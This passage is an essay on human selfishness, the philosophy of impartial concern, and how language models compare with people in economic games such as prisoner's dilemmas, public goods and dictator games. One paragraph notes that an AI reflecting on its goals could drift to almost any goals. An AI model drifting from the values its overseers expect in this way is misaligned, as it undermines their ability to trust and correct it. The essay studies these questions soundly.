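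Now put three such people in a group with one free rider. They each start by paying in 10 tokens, and in every later round they match the average that the other three members paid in the round before. Each sees two contributions of 10 and one of 0, and so pays in 6.7 in the second round, then 4.4, then 3. By the sixth round they are down to 1.3, and an observer who arrived then would think that all four were selfish. If a fourth conditional cooperator replaced the free rider, contributions would stay at 10. In this group selfishness does explain the failure, but it is the selfishness of one member in four. (Real conditional cooperators also tend to pay in slightly less than the others do, which would make contributions fall even without a free rider.)

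Some of the decline may come from players making fewer mistakes as they learn the game, rather than from their motives. *Conditional Cooperation* (Gächter 2007) describes an experiment by Palfrey and Prisbrey that tried to separate altruism from mistakes and from "warm glow", the pleasure of giving regardless of what the gift achieves. Altruism did not explain the contributions. Some players felt a warm glow, and others made errors. A confused player who learns the game and a generous player who loses heart can both pay in half at first and nothing later, so their contributions alone don't show which is which.

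In *Conditional cooperation*, Thöni and Volk (2018) combined 17 replications with more than 7,000 individual observations and again found that conditional cooperation was the most common pattern and free riding was frequent. But these may not be fixed types of people. In *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation*, Baader, Gächter and colleagues (2022) had people play eight prisoner's dilemmas in which one player moved first and the other could respond. Few second movers matched the first mover's choice, whether that was to cooperate or defect, in all eight games. Most changed their strategy as the payoffs changed. The same person may therefore cooperate conditionally when the gain from defecting is small and free ride when it is large.

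### Lost wallets

People in a laboratory know that somebody is studying them. Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues (2019), in *Civic honesty around the globe*, avoided this problem by handing in 17,303 "lost" wallets in 355 cities across 40 countries. A research assistant took each wallet to the counter of a bank, hotel, post office, museum or police station, said they had found it in the street, and left. Each wallet was a transparent case holding a key, a grocery list and business cards with the owner's email address. Some also contained the local equivalent of $13.45. The researchers then checked whether the employee emailed the owner.

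Employees reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with it. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, the researchers also tried a larger sum, and reporting rose again. They asked 299 members of the public and 279 academic economists to predict the results for the United States.

| Money in the wallet | Reported in the three countries | Public's prediction for the US | Economists' prediction for the US |
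|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 73% | 69% |
| $13.45 | 61% | 65% | 69% |
| $94.15 | 72% | 55% | 66% |

Selfish employees would have been more likely to keep wallets that held more money. So would moderately altruistic ones, since the finder gains the same extra $80 that the owner loses, and they value a dollar of the owner's less than a dollar of their own. Cohn and colleagues think people dislike seeing themselves as thieves. In their surveys, respondents said failing to return a wallet would feel more like stealing if it contained more money. Fear of punishment seems a poor explanation, because security cameras and bystanders made no meaningful difference to the money's effect on return rates.

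To test whether employees cared about the owner, the researchers left the key out of some wallets that contained $13.45. A key is valuable only to its owner. Employees were 9.2 percentage points more likely to report a wallet with a key, so some of them cared about a stranger's trouble. But employees sent no email about more than half of the wallets with a key and no money, though writing one takes a few minutes. The experiment is stronger evidence that people live up to a standard of honesty than that they care a great deal about strangers.

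Reporting rates ranged from 14% to 76% between countries, but the method may explain part of that range. China had the lowest rate, and only 7% of its wallets without money led to an email. Hung, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized studies in China*, point out that ordinary Chinese citizens seldom use email. They handed in 660 wallets without money in Beijing and Shanghai, each with a code that let the finder reach the owner through the messaging app WeChat, and finders reported 59.3% of them. The designs differ in other ways, and they warn against comparing the two rates directly. Even so, email reporting rates aren't a reliable way to rank countries by honesty.

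Cohn told the University of Zurich that we mistakenly assume our fellow human beings are selfish, but the public's predictions only partly fit this. People underestimated how often wallets with a lot of money would be returned and greatly overestimated how often empty ones would be. They seem to have overestimated both how much cash tempts strangers and how willing strangers are to take a little trouble when no cash is involved.

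### What people say, and what they expect others to do

Surveys reach far more of the world than experiments do, but respondents don't have to give up any real money. The Global Preferences Survey asked roughly 80,000 people in 76 countries how willing they were to give to good causes without expecting anything back, and how much of a windfall they would donate. Answers varied more within countries than between them, so a global or even national average is a poor guide to any particular person.

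In 2021 and 2022, interviewers for the Gallup World Poll asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would contribute 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming. Worldwide, 69% said yes, and national figures ranged from 30% to 93%. The share was 78% in the poorest fifth of countries and 62% in the richest fifth. The interviewers also asked people how many of their fellow citizens would be willing to pay. The average guess was 43% worldwide, and in all 125 countries it was lower than the share who said yes.

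Beliefs like these could cause a failure by themselves. If each of the willing 69% would pay only if they expected at least half the country to pay too, nobody would pay, because they expect only 43% to. A year later they would see that nobody had paid, and their pessimism would look justified. The other 31% would never have paid, but they wouldn't have caused the failure, because the scheme could have run without them. Making everyone kinder might help, but publishing the survey would also help, by showing people that most others are willing to pay.

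Whether this happens in practice is less certain. In the survey, people whose guess was one percentage point higher were 0.46 points more likely to say they would pay. If the higher guess caused the willingness, correcting the 26-point error would raise support by about 12 points. But willingness may instead cause the higher guess, if willing people assume that others are like them.

In an experiment for *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 3,653 adults in 11 countries. Respondents underestimated how many of their compatriots held pro-climate views, by amounts ranging from 7.5% in Indonesia to 20.8% in Brazil. Giving people the true figures had almost no effect. It may have made them slightly more willing to voice their opinion, but that effect was too small to distinguish clearly from zero. The experiment corrected beliefs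 about what others think, though, and people may respond more to learning what others would pay. Underestimates of support for climate policy can also be much larger. *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* found that Americans underestimate it by nearly half.

The 69% is also open to doubt. In an American sample, the people who said yes did give 43% more to a climate charity when they had real money to donate. But 1% of American disposable income is about $230 billion a year, and all the country's environmental and animal charities together received $24.6 billion in 2025. Some of those who say yes may be thinking of a tax, which would make everyone else pay too. That would fit the conditional cooperation in the laboratory, and it would mean that neither the survey nor the charity figures alone show what people would do under a scheme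 they trusted.

### Are institutions at fault?

In *The selfish myth driving modern economics*, Deutchman, who studies evolutionary psychology, reads this kind of evidence in nearly the opposite way from Barnett. Deutchman argues that our ancestors survived by hunting together and managing shared resources, so natural selection gave people empathy and a concern for fairness as well as self-interest. Deutchman thinks modern economic institutions fit people badly because they are built on the assumption that people are purely selfish. Deutchman would keep markets but add worker-owned businesses, stronger unions and more progressive taxes, so that people more often benefit themselves when they help the group.

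The public goods experiments give this view some support. When players can pay to punish free riders, contributions often stay high, even though the same sort of people would contribute less over time without punishment. But punishment works by restraining the selfish minority, which would be unnecessary if everyone were cooperative by nature. Deutchman also relies on the dictator game, in which players give less when they also have the option to take.

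Charity is the hardest case for Deutchman's reading. A household can help a stranger without anyone else's agreement, and American tax law rewards many donors. Bad institutions may explain why people don't trust each other to share the cost of a public good, but they are a much weaker explanation for why individual giving is only 1.7% of disposable income.

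## Whether people become less selfish when they reflect

The second step of the argument is that people would stay mostly selfish even if they reflected more. But Americans who give 1.7% of their disposable income to charity might give more if they thought harder about it. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether reason requires people to care about strangers. Psychologists have tested whether thinking about a choice, or studying ethics, changes what people do. A proof that reason requires impartiality wouldn't show that reflection makes people less selfish, since people might understand the proof and ignore it.

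### Sidgwick's two principles

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) distinguishes the claim that people pursue only their own welfare from rational egoism, the claim that they ought to. A rational egoist thinks the correct care weight is 0. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), the philosopher Henry Sidgwick tried to reconcile rational egoism with utilitarianism, the view that people should produce the greatest total happiness, and concluded that he couldn't.

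The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry Sidgwick* (2004) quotes his argument for impartiality, which runs roughly as follows:

1. From the point of view of the universe, one person's good matters no more than anyone else's.
2. A rational being should aim at good in general, and not just at one part of it.
3. So each person should care about anyone else's good as much as their own, unless it is smaller or harder to bring about.

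This implies a care weight of 1. But Sidgwick found it just as evident that giving up any of his own happiness would be irrational unless something eventually made up for the loss. He called this conflict the dualism of practical reason. By his own rules, if two apparently self-evident principles conflict, at least one must contain an error, but he couldn't tell which.

Sidgwick's argument works only on an egoist who claims that her happiness is objectively good, because he can then ask why it is better than anyone else's. It doesn't apply if she says only that she ought to pursue her own happiness. He thought the conflict between self-interest and duty would disappear if God rewarded every sacrifice, and he spent years on psychical research, looking for evidence of life after death. He also thought that most people would be happier if they cared more about others, so a sensible egoist would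 cultivate some sympathy, but this doesn't resolve the conflict for a soldier who dies for his comrades.

Parfit thought Sidgwick had overstated the problem, because impartial reasons can be stronger or weaker than personal ones. He argued that when one act would be better impartially and another would be better for ourselves or those close to us, we often have sufficient reason to do either. On this view, someone might rationally keep £100 that would do a stranger somewhat more good, but probably not £100 that would save ten lives. Reason would then permit a range of care weights, and something else would have to explain where in that range a thoughtful person ends up.

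### Nagel's burn ward

In his 1979 lectures, *The Limits of Objectivity*, Thomas Nagel argues that egoism about pain is unreasonable. He imagines a man in hospital with severe burns. The man understands that his own pain gives him a reason to want a painkiller, and that his groaning neighbour's pain gives the neighbour a reason to want one. But he asks why the neighbour's pain should give *him* any reason to want the neighbour to have one. Nagel calls this question crazy, because the neighbour's pain is just as awful as the man's own, and that gives him a reason to want it relieved.

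Behind the example is an argument in four steps:

1. If one person has a reason to do something, some general form of that reason applies to anyone in similar circumstances.
2. For pain, the general form could be that everyone has a reason to stop their own pain, or that everyone has a reason to want any pain to stop.
3. People want their pain to stop because of what it feels like. Nobody has to teach them to want this, and it isn't a personal project like running a marathon.
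4. So the most plausible view, from a standpoint that belongs to nobody in particular, is that pain is simply bad, and everyone has a reason to want it to stop.

The last step is the disputed one. Carlson (1990), in *Pain and the quantum leap to agent-neutral value*, objects that two pains can be equally awful without either being bad for everyone, since each might be awful only for the person who has it. Rachels (2002) examined several arguments of this kind from Nagel's work and concluded that all but one fail utterly.

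Nagel doesn't accuse the egoist of contradiction. He had tried a stronger argument in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). The philosopher Christine Korsgaard explains that it rests on the idea of oneself as one person among others who are equally real. On that account, an egoist implicitly denies that other people are real. Nagel gave up the argument after Nicholas Sturgeon criticised it in 1974.

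Thomas (2026), in *The Solipsism of Self-Interest*, imagines a being who knows every fact about two people, A and B, including how it feels to be each of them. If this being became A, it would learn nothing new, so Thomas argues that "this happiness is mine" can't add a reason to promote that happiness. An egoist could answer that becoming A can give the being a new reason without teaching it anything new. For example, if A owes the bank money, the being already knows about the debt, but it has to repay the debt only once it becomes A.

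Even if Nagel's argument works, people could accept it while caring very little about others. A care weight of 0.001 would be enough, because the man in the burn ward can want his neighbour to have a painkiller without giving up his own dose. Nagel says only that the value of stopping pain is impersonal "at least in part", and he leaves open how far people may put their own interests first, so somebody could agree with everything he says about pain and still give almost nothing to charity.

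### Singer's escalator

In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), Peter Singer argues that reasoning can lead people to care about others outside their own group. He compares reason to an escalator because it takes people to conclusions they didn't plan to reach. People who live in a group have to justify their conduct to one another, and they can't persuade others by saying "it's good for me." They have to offer reasons the others could accept, which means treating their own interests as no more important than anyone else's. Once they do this within the group, in his view, they have no good reason to count outsiders' interests for less.

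But a rule can treat everyone alike without requiring anyone to be impartial. Most people already accept one such rule, that everybody may put their own children first. People can also give impartial reasons in public and go on doing what suits them.

Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek later made another argument in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* (2012). They claim that evolution helps to resolve Sidgwick's dualism in favour of impartiality. Natural selection would have made our ancestors feel that they and their children mattered most whether or not this was true, so the feeling is poor evidence that it is true. It would not have favoured equal concern for strangers. They argue that people can recognise the principle of equal concern through a general ability to reason, which evolved because it was useful and which also lets people do mathematics that never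 helped anyone survive. They conclude that the evolutionary explanation removes support for rival principles but not for impartiality.

Roger Crisp (2025), in a paper with the same title, points out that pure egoism escapes the argument as easily as impartiality does. Selection would have favoured people who cared about their relatives and somewhat more about themselves, which is neither egoism nor impartiality. Besides, nobody doubts that 7 + 5 = 12 just because arithmetic was useful to our ancestors. If a useful origin did discredit a belief, the argument might also discredit the belief that suffering is bad, since evolution gave people their horror of pain. An impartial person needs that belief to know what to prevent.

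Even so, Crisp, who defended a version of Sidgwick's dualism in 2006, now has doubts about whether self-interest is rational. He imagines one planet where people throw away wellbeing for no reason, and another where they sacrifice their own good for others because they don't care whose good it is. The people on the first planet seem less rational to him. He also suspects that egoism depends on a belief in a lasting self that may not survive scrutiny, although an egoist could reply that he only wants a particular series of connected experiences to go well.

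Crisp advises suspending judgement because equally capable philosophers disagree, and he thinks agreement in ethics looks as distant now as it did a century ago. This is some evidence that reflection doesn't lead everyone to the same view, since these philosophers have spent whole careers on the question.

### How a mind comes to favour itself

Wei Dai, who writes about decision theory, starts further back. *Where do selfish values come from?* asks how a mind can come to care about itself in particular, given that nobody is born with a detailed description of themselves in their brain. Dai lists three ways to build a selfish agent:

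- It could care only about what it perceives, such as its own pleasure.
- Its goals could contain a detailed description of one individual from the start.
- It could begin by caring about everyone and then, with each observation it makes, stop caring about anybody who hasn't made the same observation.

The built-in description doesn't fit human beings, and the other two designs produce agents that would want to change themselves. In a comment below the essay, Dai gives the example of an egoist who cares only about their own future pleasure and is about to be copied. Afterwards, one copy will choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist wants that copy to choose the two units, since both copies will be the egoist's future selves. But that copy will feel only its own pleasure, so it will take the one unit. The egoist would therefore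 do better to become a different kind of agent before being copied.

A person who discovers that their values have this flaw might freeze those values as they are, or might decide that narrowing their concern was a mistake and undo it. Someone who undid all of the narrowing, back to the first observation, would no longer be selfish. Dai doesn't say which option is right, but suggests that selfishness may raise as many hard philosophical problems as altruism does.

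One of the essay's readers doubts that the brain needs a description. It could point at whichever person it is in, much as a stored file position finds the right data as long as it stays on the same computer. That seems good enough for ordinary life, where nobody gets copied. Dai's puzzle weakens the idea that a consistent mind would naturally end up selfish, but it gives little reason to expect that people would notice the inconsistency or mind it.

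### Values that might survive long reflection

Some people hope that humans would come to share roughly the same values if they reflected for long enough. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism*, calls this a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". Yudkowsky argues that a machine's false beliefs get corrected when predictions based on them fail, but nothing similar corrects its goals. An AI system that reflects on its goals could therefore end up with almost any goals, which is one reason to ask whether the apparent values of today's models would last. Carlsmith asks why the same argument wouldn't apply to people.

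Selfishness makes agreement even harder. If Bob wants good things for Bob and Sally wants good things for Sally, they want different futures even if their characters are identical. Carlsmith grants that selfish desires might fade on reflection, or might be satisfied so fully that impartial ones take over, but he thinks anyone who relies on this needs to argue for it. People who say that selfishness would survive reflection need an argument too.

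Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, asks whether most people with power would come to an accurate view of what makes the future good and want to act on it. They doubt it, even under favourable conditions. People now agree about health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any purpose, and partly because few have reflected very far. With much more reflection, people's views may end up far apart.

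The essay's main argument applies whether or not moral truths exist. If they do, most people will probably find them strange, and may learn them without being moved to act on them, or avoid learning them. If they don't, people who start from different intuitions and reflect in different ways have little reason to arrive at the same view.

Much of this concerns disagreement, and people can disagree deeply without being selfish. The second step depends on whether people would want to follow their own reflections. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone who is buying a birthday present for their partner but suspects that, after countless years of thought, they would see no special reason to favour their partner over anyone else. Would this person put the present back? Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that most people would find such a reflective self alien, expect reflection to leave their views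 unchanged, or see no sense in the exercise. A selfish person with a brilliant AI adviser might just ask how to get more of what they already want.

David Althaus, who works on risks of extreme future suffering, worries more about malevolence and fanaticism than about ordinary selfishness. Sadists who approve of their own sadism don't want to lose it through reflection, and fanatical ideologies often forbid the doubt that reflection requires. In a pilot survey, Althaus found that 22% of religious participants at least tentatively agreed that if hell didn't exist, we should create it to punish sinners, though agreeing with a survey statement is very different from acting on it. Fanatics may also be quite unselfish, and even die for their cause, so a population could become less selfish in a way that made the future worse.

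### From ten seconds to a career in ethics

In 2012, David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported that people cooperate more when they have less time to think. Groups of four played a single public goods game with a doubled pot. The experimenters told some players to decide within ten seconds and others to wait at least that long. The hurried players contributed more, which suggested that the first impulse is generous and that thinking makes people greedier. (Some language models also cooperate less when they reason step by step.)

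In 2017, 21 laboratories repeated one of these experiments and published the combined results. About 66% of the hurried players missed the ten-second deadline, while 7.5% of the players told to wait answered too soon. Among players who kept to the time limits, those in a hurry contributed 10.4 percentage points more, compared with 15.3 in the original study. That comparison is unfair, because people who can decide in ten seconds may differ from people who can't. With everyone included, the hurried players contributed 0.4 points less, whereas in the original data they contributed 8.6 points more. Hurrying people apparently had no effect on average, but the test was weak because most of the hurried players took longer than ten seconds.

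Professional ethicists spend years thinking about morality, but they may not behave better as a result. Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust (2014) surveyed ethicists, other philosophers and professors in other fields about matters such as voting, charity, keeping in touch with their mothers and eating meat, and checked some of the answers against what the professors had done. Ethicists behaved no better overall. For example, 60% of ethicists said that regularly eating mammals was bad, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. The difference in behavior was much smaller, with 37% of ethicists having eaten mammal meat at their last evening meal, compared with 45% of professors outside philosophy. But people choose to become ethicists, so the survey can't show how the same people would have behaved if they had studied another subject.

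In a later experiment, Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Singer (2020) randomly assigned 1,143 students in four large philosophy courses to discussion groups on either the ethics of eating meat or charitable giving. The students read an article and discussed it for 50 minutes. The researchers then examined campus food receipts for 495 of the students. Among purchases of $4.99 or more, the share that included meat fell by about a seventh, from 52% to 45%, in the groups that had discussed meat, and stayed at 52% in the others. In a follow-up with different students, the share in the meat-discussion groups fell from 51% to 42%. The receipts don't show what the students ate elsewhere, and buying less meat doesn't necessarily mean that someone has become more generous to people.

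Trials with charity test the question more directly. Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman held a contest to find the philosophical argument that would persuade people to give the most. In the winning entry, Matthew Lindauer and Singer describe an eye disease that blinds people in poor countries and say that as little as $25 can prevent a case. They ask how much readers would pay to save their own child's sight, suggest that most would pay at least $25,000 if they could, and add that a poor child's suffering must matter more than a thousandth as much as their own child's. This is almost a care-weight calculation, with the reader's child in place of the reader. People who read the argument promised an average of $3.98 from a possible $10 bonus, compared with $2.58 among people who read a neutral text.

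Most arguments have less effect. In four experiments by Schwitzgebel, Christopher McVey and Joshua May, participants gave about $1 more after reading a story about a child whom donations had helped, while philosophical arguments had little or no effect. The winning entry may have worked because it made readers picture a child going blind. Participants also risk very little when they give away more of a bonus they will probably never receive.

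### What would count as reflection

The second step is about people who have thought for years and know far more than they do now. Experiments that last minutes can't show what such people would do. A student who gives up meat for a week hasn't had to find new recipes or put up with teasing relatives, and may still slip back. A second lesson might have as much effect as the first, or none if the first had already persuaded everyone who was open to it. Experimenters also choose which argument people hear, whereas years of free reflection would include arguments for looking after oneself, which people are good at finding.

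Better information can change what people do without making them care more about others. People who learn that a charity does far more good than they had thought may start giving to it. They would then seem less selfish, though only their beliefs had changed. Similarly, donors who learn that a charity wastes most of its money may stop giving and seem more selfish.

Some accounts of reflection require much more than information. John Rawls read Sidgwick as defining a person's good by what they would want if they foresaw all the consequences of their choices and fully imagined them. If people had to imagine a stranger's pain as vividly as their own, many would probably care more about strangers. But much of that sympathy would come from the procedure itself, and a rational egoist could fairly ask why imagining other people's pain this way counts as thinking more clearly.

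How much reflection changes people also depends on who chooses the procedure. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare people who reflect only within limits to politicians, who pick advisers to help them carry out their views rather than to tell them those views are wrong. People who choose their own advisers and can stop whenever they like will probably stay about as selfish as they are now, except where better information changes them. A procedure that made them feel every stranger's suffering might change them a lot, but few selfish people would volunteer for it.

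## Models and people playing the same economic games

The fourth step of the argument is that frontier models care more for others than a typical person does. This is easiest to check when models and people face the same choice, as in economic games, where a researcher can give a model nearly the same instructions that people received in a laboratory. Some models cooperate far more than people do in these games, and others hardly cooperate at all.

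In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games, making 826,990 decisions in total. The models played competitive games such as auctions in much the same way, and they were about equally good at coordinating with a partner and thinking several steps ahead. They differed widely in how often they cooperated when defecting would have paid better. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time, while GPT-5 Nano, a small, cheap OpenAI model, cooperated 1.5% of the time. People cooperate about 37% of the time when they play a prisoner's dilemma only once.

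How often a model cooperated depended more on its developer than on its size or ability to reason. Anthropic's four larger models cooperated between 69% and 72% of the time, and its smaller Haiku models about 40%. The cooperation rate of Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over successive versions, while that of OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% to 1.5%. OpenAI's larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time.

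The comparison with people's 37% is not quite fair. The models usually played ten rounds with the same opponent, which gives even a selfish player a reason to cooperate, since doing so may keep the opponent cooperating. The models also didn't all face the same opponents. The nine frontier models played only against simple programs, such as one that always defects and one that copies its opponent's last move, while the other 16 also played one another. A model that reciprocates will look more cooperative against more cooperative opponents. But the difference in opponents can't explain most of the gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Nano. In rounds just after the opponent had cooperated, Claude cooperated 92.8% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 2.1%.

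### When cooperation no longer pays

A selfish player no longer has a reason to cooperate in the last round, and the prompts included the number of rounds. People cooperate in only 10% to 20% of last rounds, while Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 56.9%. Gemini 3 Pro played as a clever selfish player would, cooperating more than half the time through the ninth round and never in the tenth.

In the standard version of Affonso's prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player nothing. A player who expects the other to cooperate in the last round gives up 2 points by cooperating too, and the other gains 3. Making that choice requires a care weight above two thirds. But a player with a care weight that high should also cooperate with a defector, which gives up 1 point and gives the other player 4. Claude cooperated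 in only 4.5% of rounds that followed a defection. Some of that retaliation may have been an attempt to win back the opponent's cooperation. Still, Claude resembles the conditional cooperators among people more than it resembles someone with a high, fixed care weight. Affonso adds that Claude may just fail to apply the usual selfish reasoning about last rounds.

In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a similar split between developers when models played 20 rounds against scripted partners, some generous and some exploitative. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same overall cooperation rates, between 52% and 57%, and on average cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with exploitative ones. But in the last round with a generous partner, Claude always cooperated, GPT-5.2 always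 defected, and Gemini 3 always cooperated if the prompt had said the partner had a good reputation. The partner's strategy accounted for far more of the variation in the models' choices than in those of people who had played the same game, partly because people differ so much from one another.

In a third comparison, three of the five models cooperated more than people did, but not necessarily out of kindness. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, had five small open models play 100 rounds of the game and compared them with an earlier experiment on people. The people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner, but only 28.5% when their partners kept changing. Qwen 2.5 cooperated in every round of both versions, and two other models cooperated at least 87% of the time in each. But the prompt told the models to maximise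 their own points, so those that cooperated with changing partners may have misunderstood the game or ignored the instruction.

Whatever made the models cooperate, all five scored higher than the average person when partners changed (233 to 300 points, against 157), because their partners mostly cooperated too. If "better values" means values that give a group better results, even an unthinking habit of cooperation could count when partners also cooperate. These models are small, though, so they are weak evidence about frontier models.

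### A dislike of being ahead

Cooperation rates don't reveal what a player is trying to achieve. In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a formula for people who dislike unequal outcomes:

u = own − α·max(other − own, 0) − β·max(own − other, 0)

Here *own* and *other* are the two players' payoffs. The number α, often called envy, measures how much a player dislikes having less than the other, and β, often called guilt, measures how much they dislike having more. For a selfish player, both are 0.

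Suppose a dictator has £100 to divide. While the dictator is ahead, giving away another pound costs £1 and narrows the gap by £2, so it changes *u* by 2β − 1. The dictator should therefore keep everything if β is below 0.5, and give until the split is even if β is above 0.5. No dictator of this kind gives more than half, because each pound beyond an even split would cost £1 and also put the recipient further ahead.

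Chen, Hansen and Lu's *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics* reports a β of 0.67 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 0.24 for people. The formula predicts that GPT-4o will divide the money evenly and the average person will keep it all. Human dictators give away 28% on average, which the formula allows because some people have a β above 0.5. But many dictators give something between nothing and half, such as £20, which this simple form of the formula can't produce.

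For a player who is ahead, the estimates give a care weight of β/(1 − β), which is about 2 for GPT-4o and 0.32 for people. GPT-4o therefore seems to value a poorer partner's points twice as much as its own. When GPT-4o is behind, its α of 0.18 makes the care weight slightly negative. A player with these weights would pay £1 to give a poorer partner 60p, which leaves the pair worse off in total, and would refuse to let a richer partner have a pound at no cost to itself. An impartial player who wanted as much good as possible for everyone would do neither, so GPT-4o is generous in a different way.

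The estimates come from *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*. Lu, Chen and Hansen (2025) ran GPT-4o through 18 scenarios in each of 50 sessions and compared its choices with those of 112 people in an earlier study. The scenarios included prisoner's dilemmas in which one player moved first, trust games and ultimatum games. In the trust game, one player can invest money with another, who then either shares the proceeds or keeps nearly all of them. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a division and the other can refuse it, leaving both with very little.

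| Choice | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate as first mover | 30% | 97% |
| Cooperate after the other has cooperated | 31% | 98% |
| Cooperate after the other has defected | 6% | 2% |
| Invest in the trust game | 44% | 97% |
| Share the proceeds with the investor | 33% | 95% |
| Propose an even split in the ultimatum game | 51% | 96% |
| Accept an uneven split | 91% | 92% |

In one version of the trust game, the second player could keep 90 points and leave the investor 10, or share so that each got 50. Sharing meant giving up 40 points for the investor to gain 40, which takes a care weight of 1, and 18% of people shared. In another version, sharing meant giving up only 10 points for the investor to gain 50, which takes a care weight of 0.2, and 51% shared. People were clearly weighing how much they would lose, though some were probably repaying the investor's trust rather than acting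 on a general concern for strangers. GPT-4o shared in 88% of sessions with the first version and in every session with the second.

GPT-4o was less kind in the ultimatum game. When the other player proposed to keep 85 points and give GPT-4o 15, it refused in 46% of sessions, while only 19% of people did. Refusing left GPT-4o with 5 fewer points and the other player with 75 fewer.

The full formula in this experiment has one more term, which gives some weight to what a player would earn if everyone acted as they do. Chen and colleagues call this motive Kantian, since it reflects the question "What if everybody did that?" They estimate that people give it a weight of 0.10, while GPT-4o's weight is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They call such assistants "nice but naïve". Lu and colleagues report slightly different estimates for GPT-4o, with a β of 0.61, an α of 0.04 and a small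 but detectable Kantian weight of 0.05. In both sets of estimates, GPT-4o's weight on guilt is much higher than people's and its Kantian weight is lower.

The Kantian motive can resolve coordination failures that concern for others can't, such as two altruists stuck hunting hare. A hunter who asks what would happen if everyone did the same will see that everyone hunting stag is better, and with a Kantian weight above 0.75 would hunt stag even if certain of catching nothing. For the doubled pot with four players, the Kantian weight needed is one third, the same as the care weight needed. People's Kantian weight of 0.10 is well below both thresholds, so GPT-4o's lack of the motive may make little difference in practice.

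### Does reasoning make models greedier?

GPT-4o doesn't reason through a problem before answering unless prompted to. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) tested how such prompting affects its cooperation. They had it play a single-round public goods game with four players and a doubled pot, 100 times in each condition. When it answered directly, it contributed in 96 games. When it reasoned through five or six steps first, its cooperation fell by about 60%, and with 15 steps it contributed in 33 games. Asking it to reconsider its first answer reduced cooperation by 57.7%.

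GPT-4o wrote the reasoning steps itself, and in one trial the last step was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest". A player following that step will naturally keep the money, so the trial shows what GPT-4o includes in careful thinking, not that careful thinking favours selfishness.

Li and Shirado also compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same developers.

| Models compared (ordinary / reasoning) | Contributed to the pot | Average gift as dictator |
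|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 96% / 20% | 50% / 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 100% / 2% | 47% / 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 23% / 0% | 49% / 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 99% / 93% | 41% / 32% |

Reasoning lowered every figure, but in the dictator game even the least generous model, DeepSeek-R1, gave away about as much as the average person does. In the public goods game, the models' contributions fell sharply, though Claude's fell only a little.

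They then put copies of GPT-4o and o1 in groups of four for ten rounds. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, and all-o1 groups earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free riding on them, but the more copies of o1 a group contained, the less it earned. In groups with two of each, cooperation began at 57.5% and ended below 50%. Every group had the same rules and information, so this is an unusually clear case of selfish play causing a coordination failure.

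Li and Shirado compare their result with the finding that people contribute more when hurried, but the later replication of that experiment makes the parallel doubtful.

Newer models don't follow the pattern reliably. Affonso tested two of them with and without extended reasoning, which made almost no difference to how often they cooperated. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rates were 39.3% and 39.8%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without extended reasoning and 26.5% with it. The reasoning models that de Melo and colleagues tested cooperated at least as much as most of the older models, whose rates ranged from 43% to 57%, although the two generations differ in many ways besides reasoning.

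OpenAI's small models come closest to matching Li and Shirado's results. In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, o3-mini and o4-mini almost never cooperated, and GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano seldom did in Affonso's games. Li and Shirado ran their main comparison on single games, while the tests of newer models used repeated ones, in which a calculating player has good reason to cooperate. The last round is the nearest equivalent to a single game, and there GPT-5.2 defected even on generous partners. Some reasoning models evidently still stop cooperating once they can't gain from it. The larger Claude models mostly keep cooperating, so reasoning doesn't force a model to become greedy.

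### Disguises, stakes and advice

Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 96 of 100 one-shot prisoner's dilemmas in Li and Shirado's study, but only 8.3% of the time in Affonso's repeated games, even though repetition should encourage cooperation. The two studies also used different wording and opponents. If such changes can shift a model's cooperation rate this much, no single game can measure how much the model cares about others.

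Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) tested this directly with downloadable models in *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper. In an ordinary dictator game, most of the models offered close to half, though Google's Gemma 3 offered nothing. The researchers then disguised the game, in one version as a currency trade. A trader could offer an institutional buyer a discount, and would receive the full market price if the buyer refused. Like the dictator, the trader earns most by offering nothing. Offers now fell towards zero, and those of Meta's two Llama 4 models fell all the way to zero.

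Based on the models' written reasoning, Cook and colleagues think the disguise worked partly because it steered the models away from what they had read about such games. But the disguise also changed who would benefit. People's generosity depends on the setting too. A kind person who would share £10 with a stranger wouldn't normally give a bank a discount, and we wouldn't call her a hypocrite for that.

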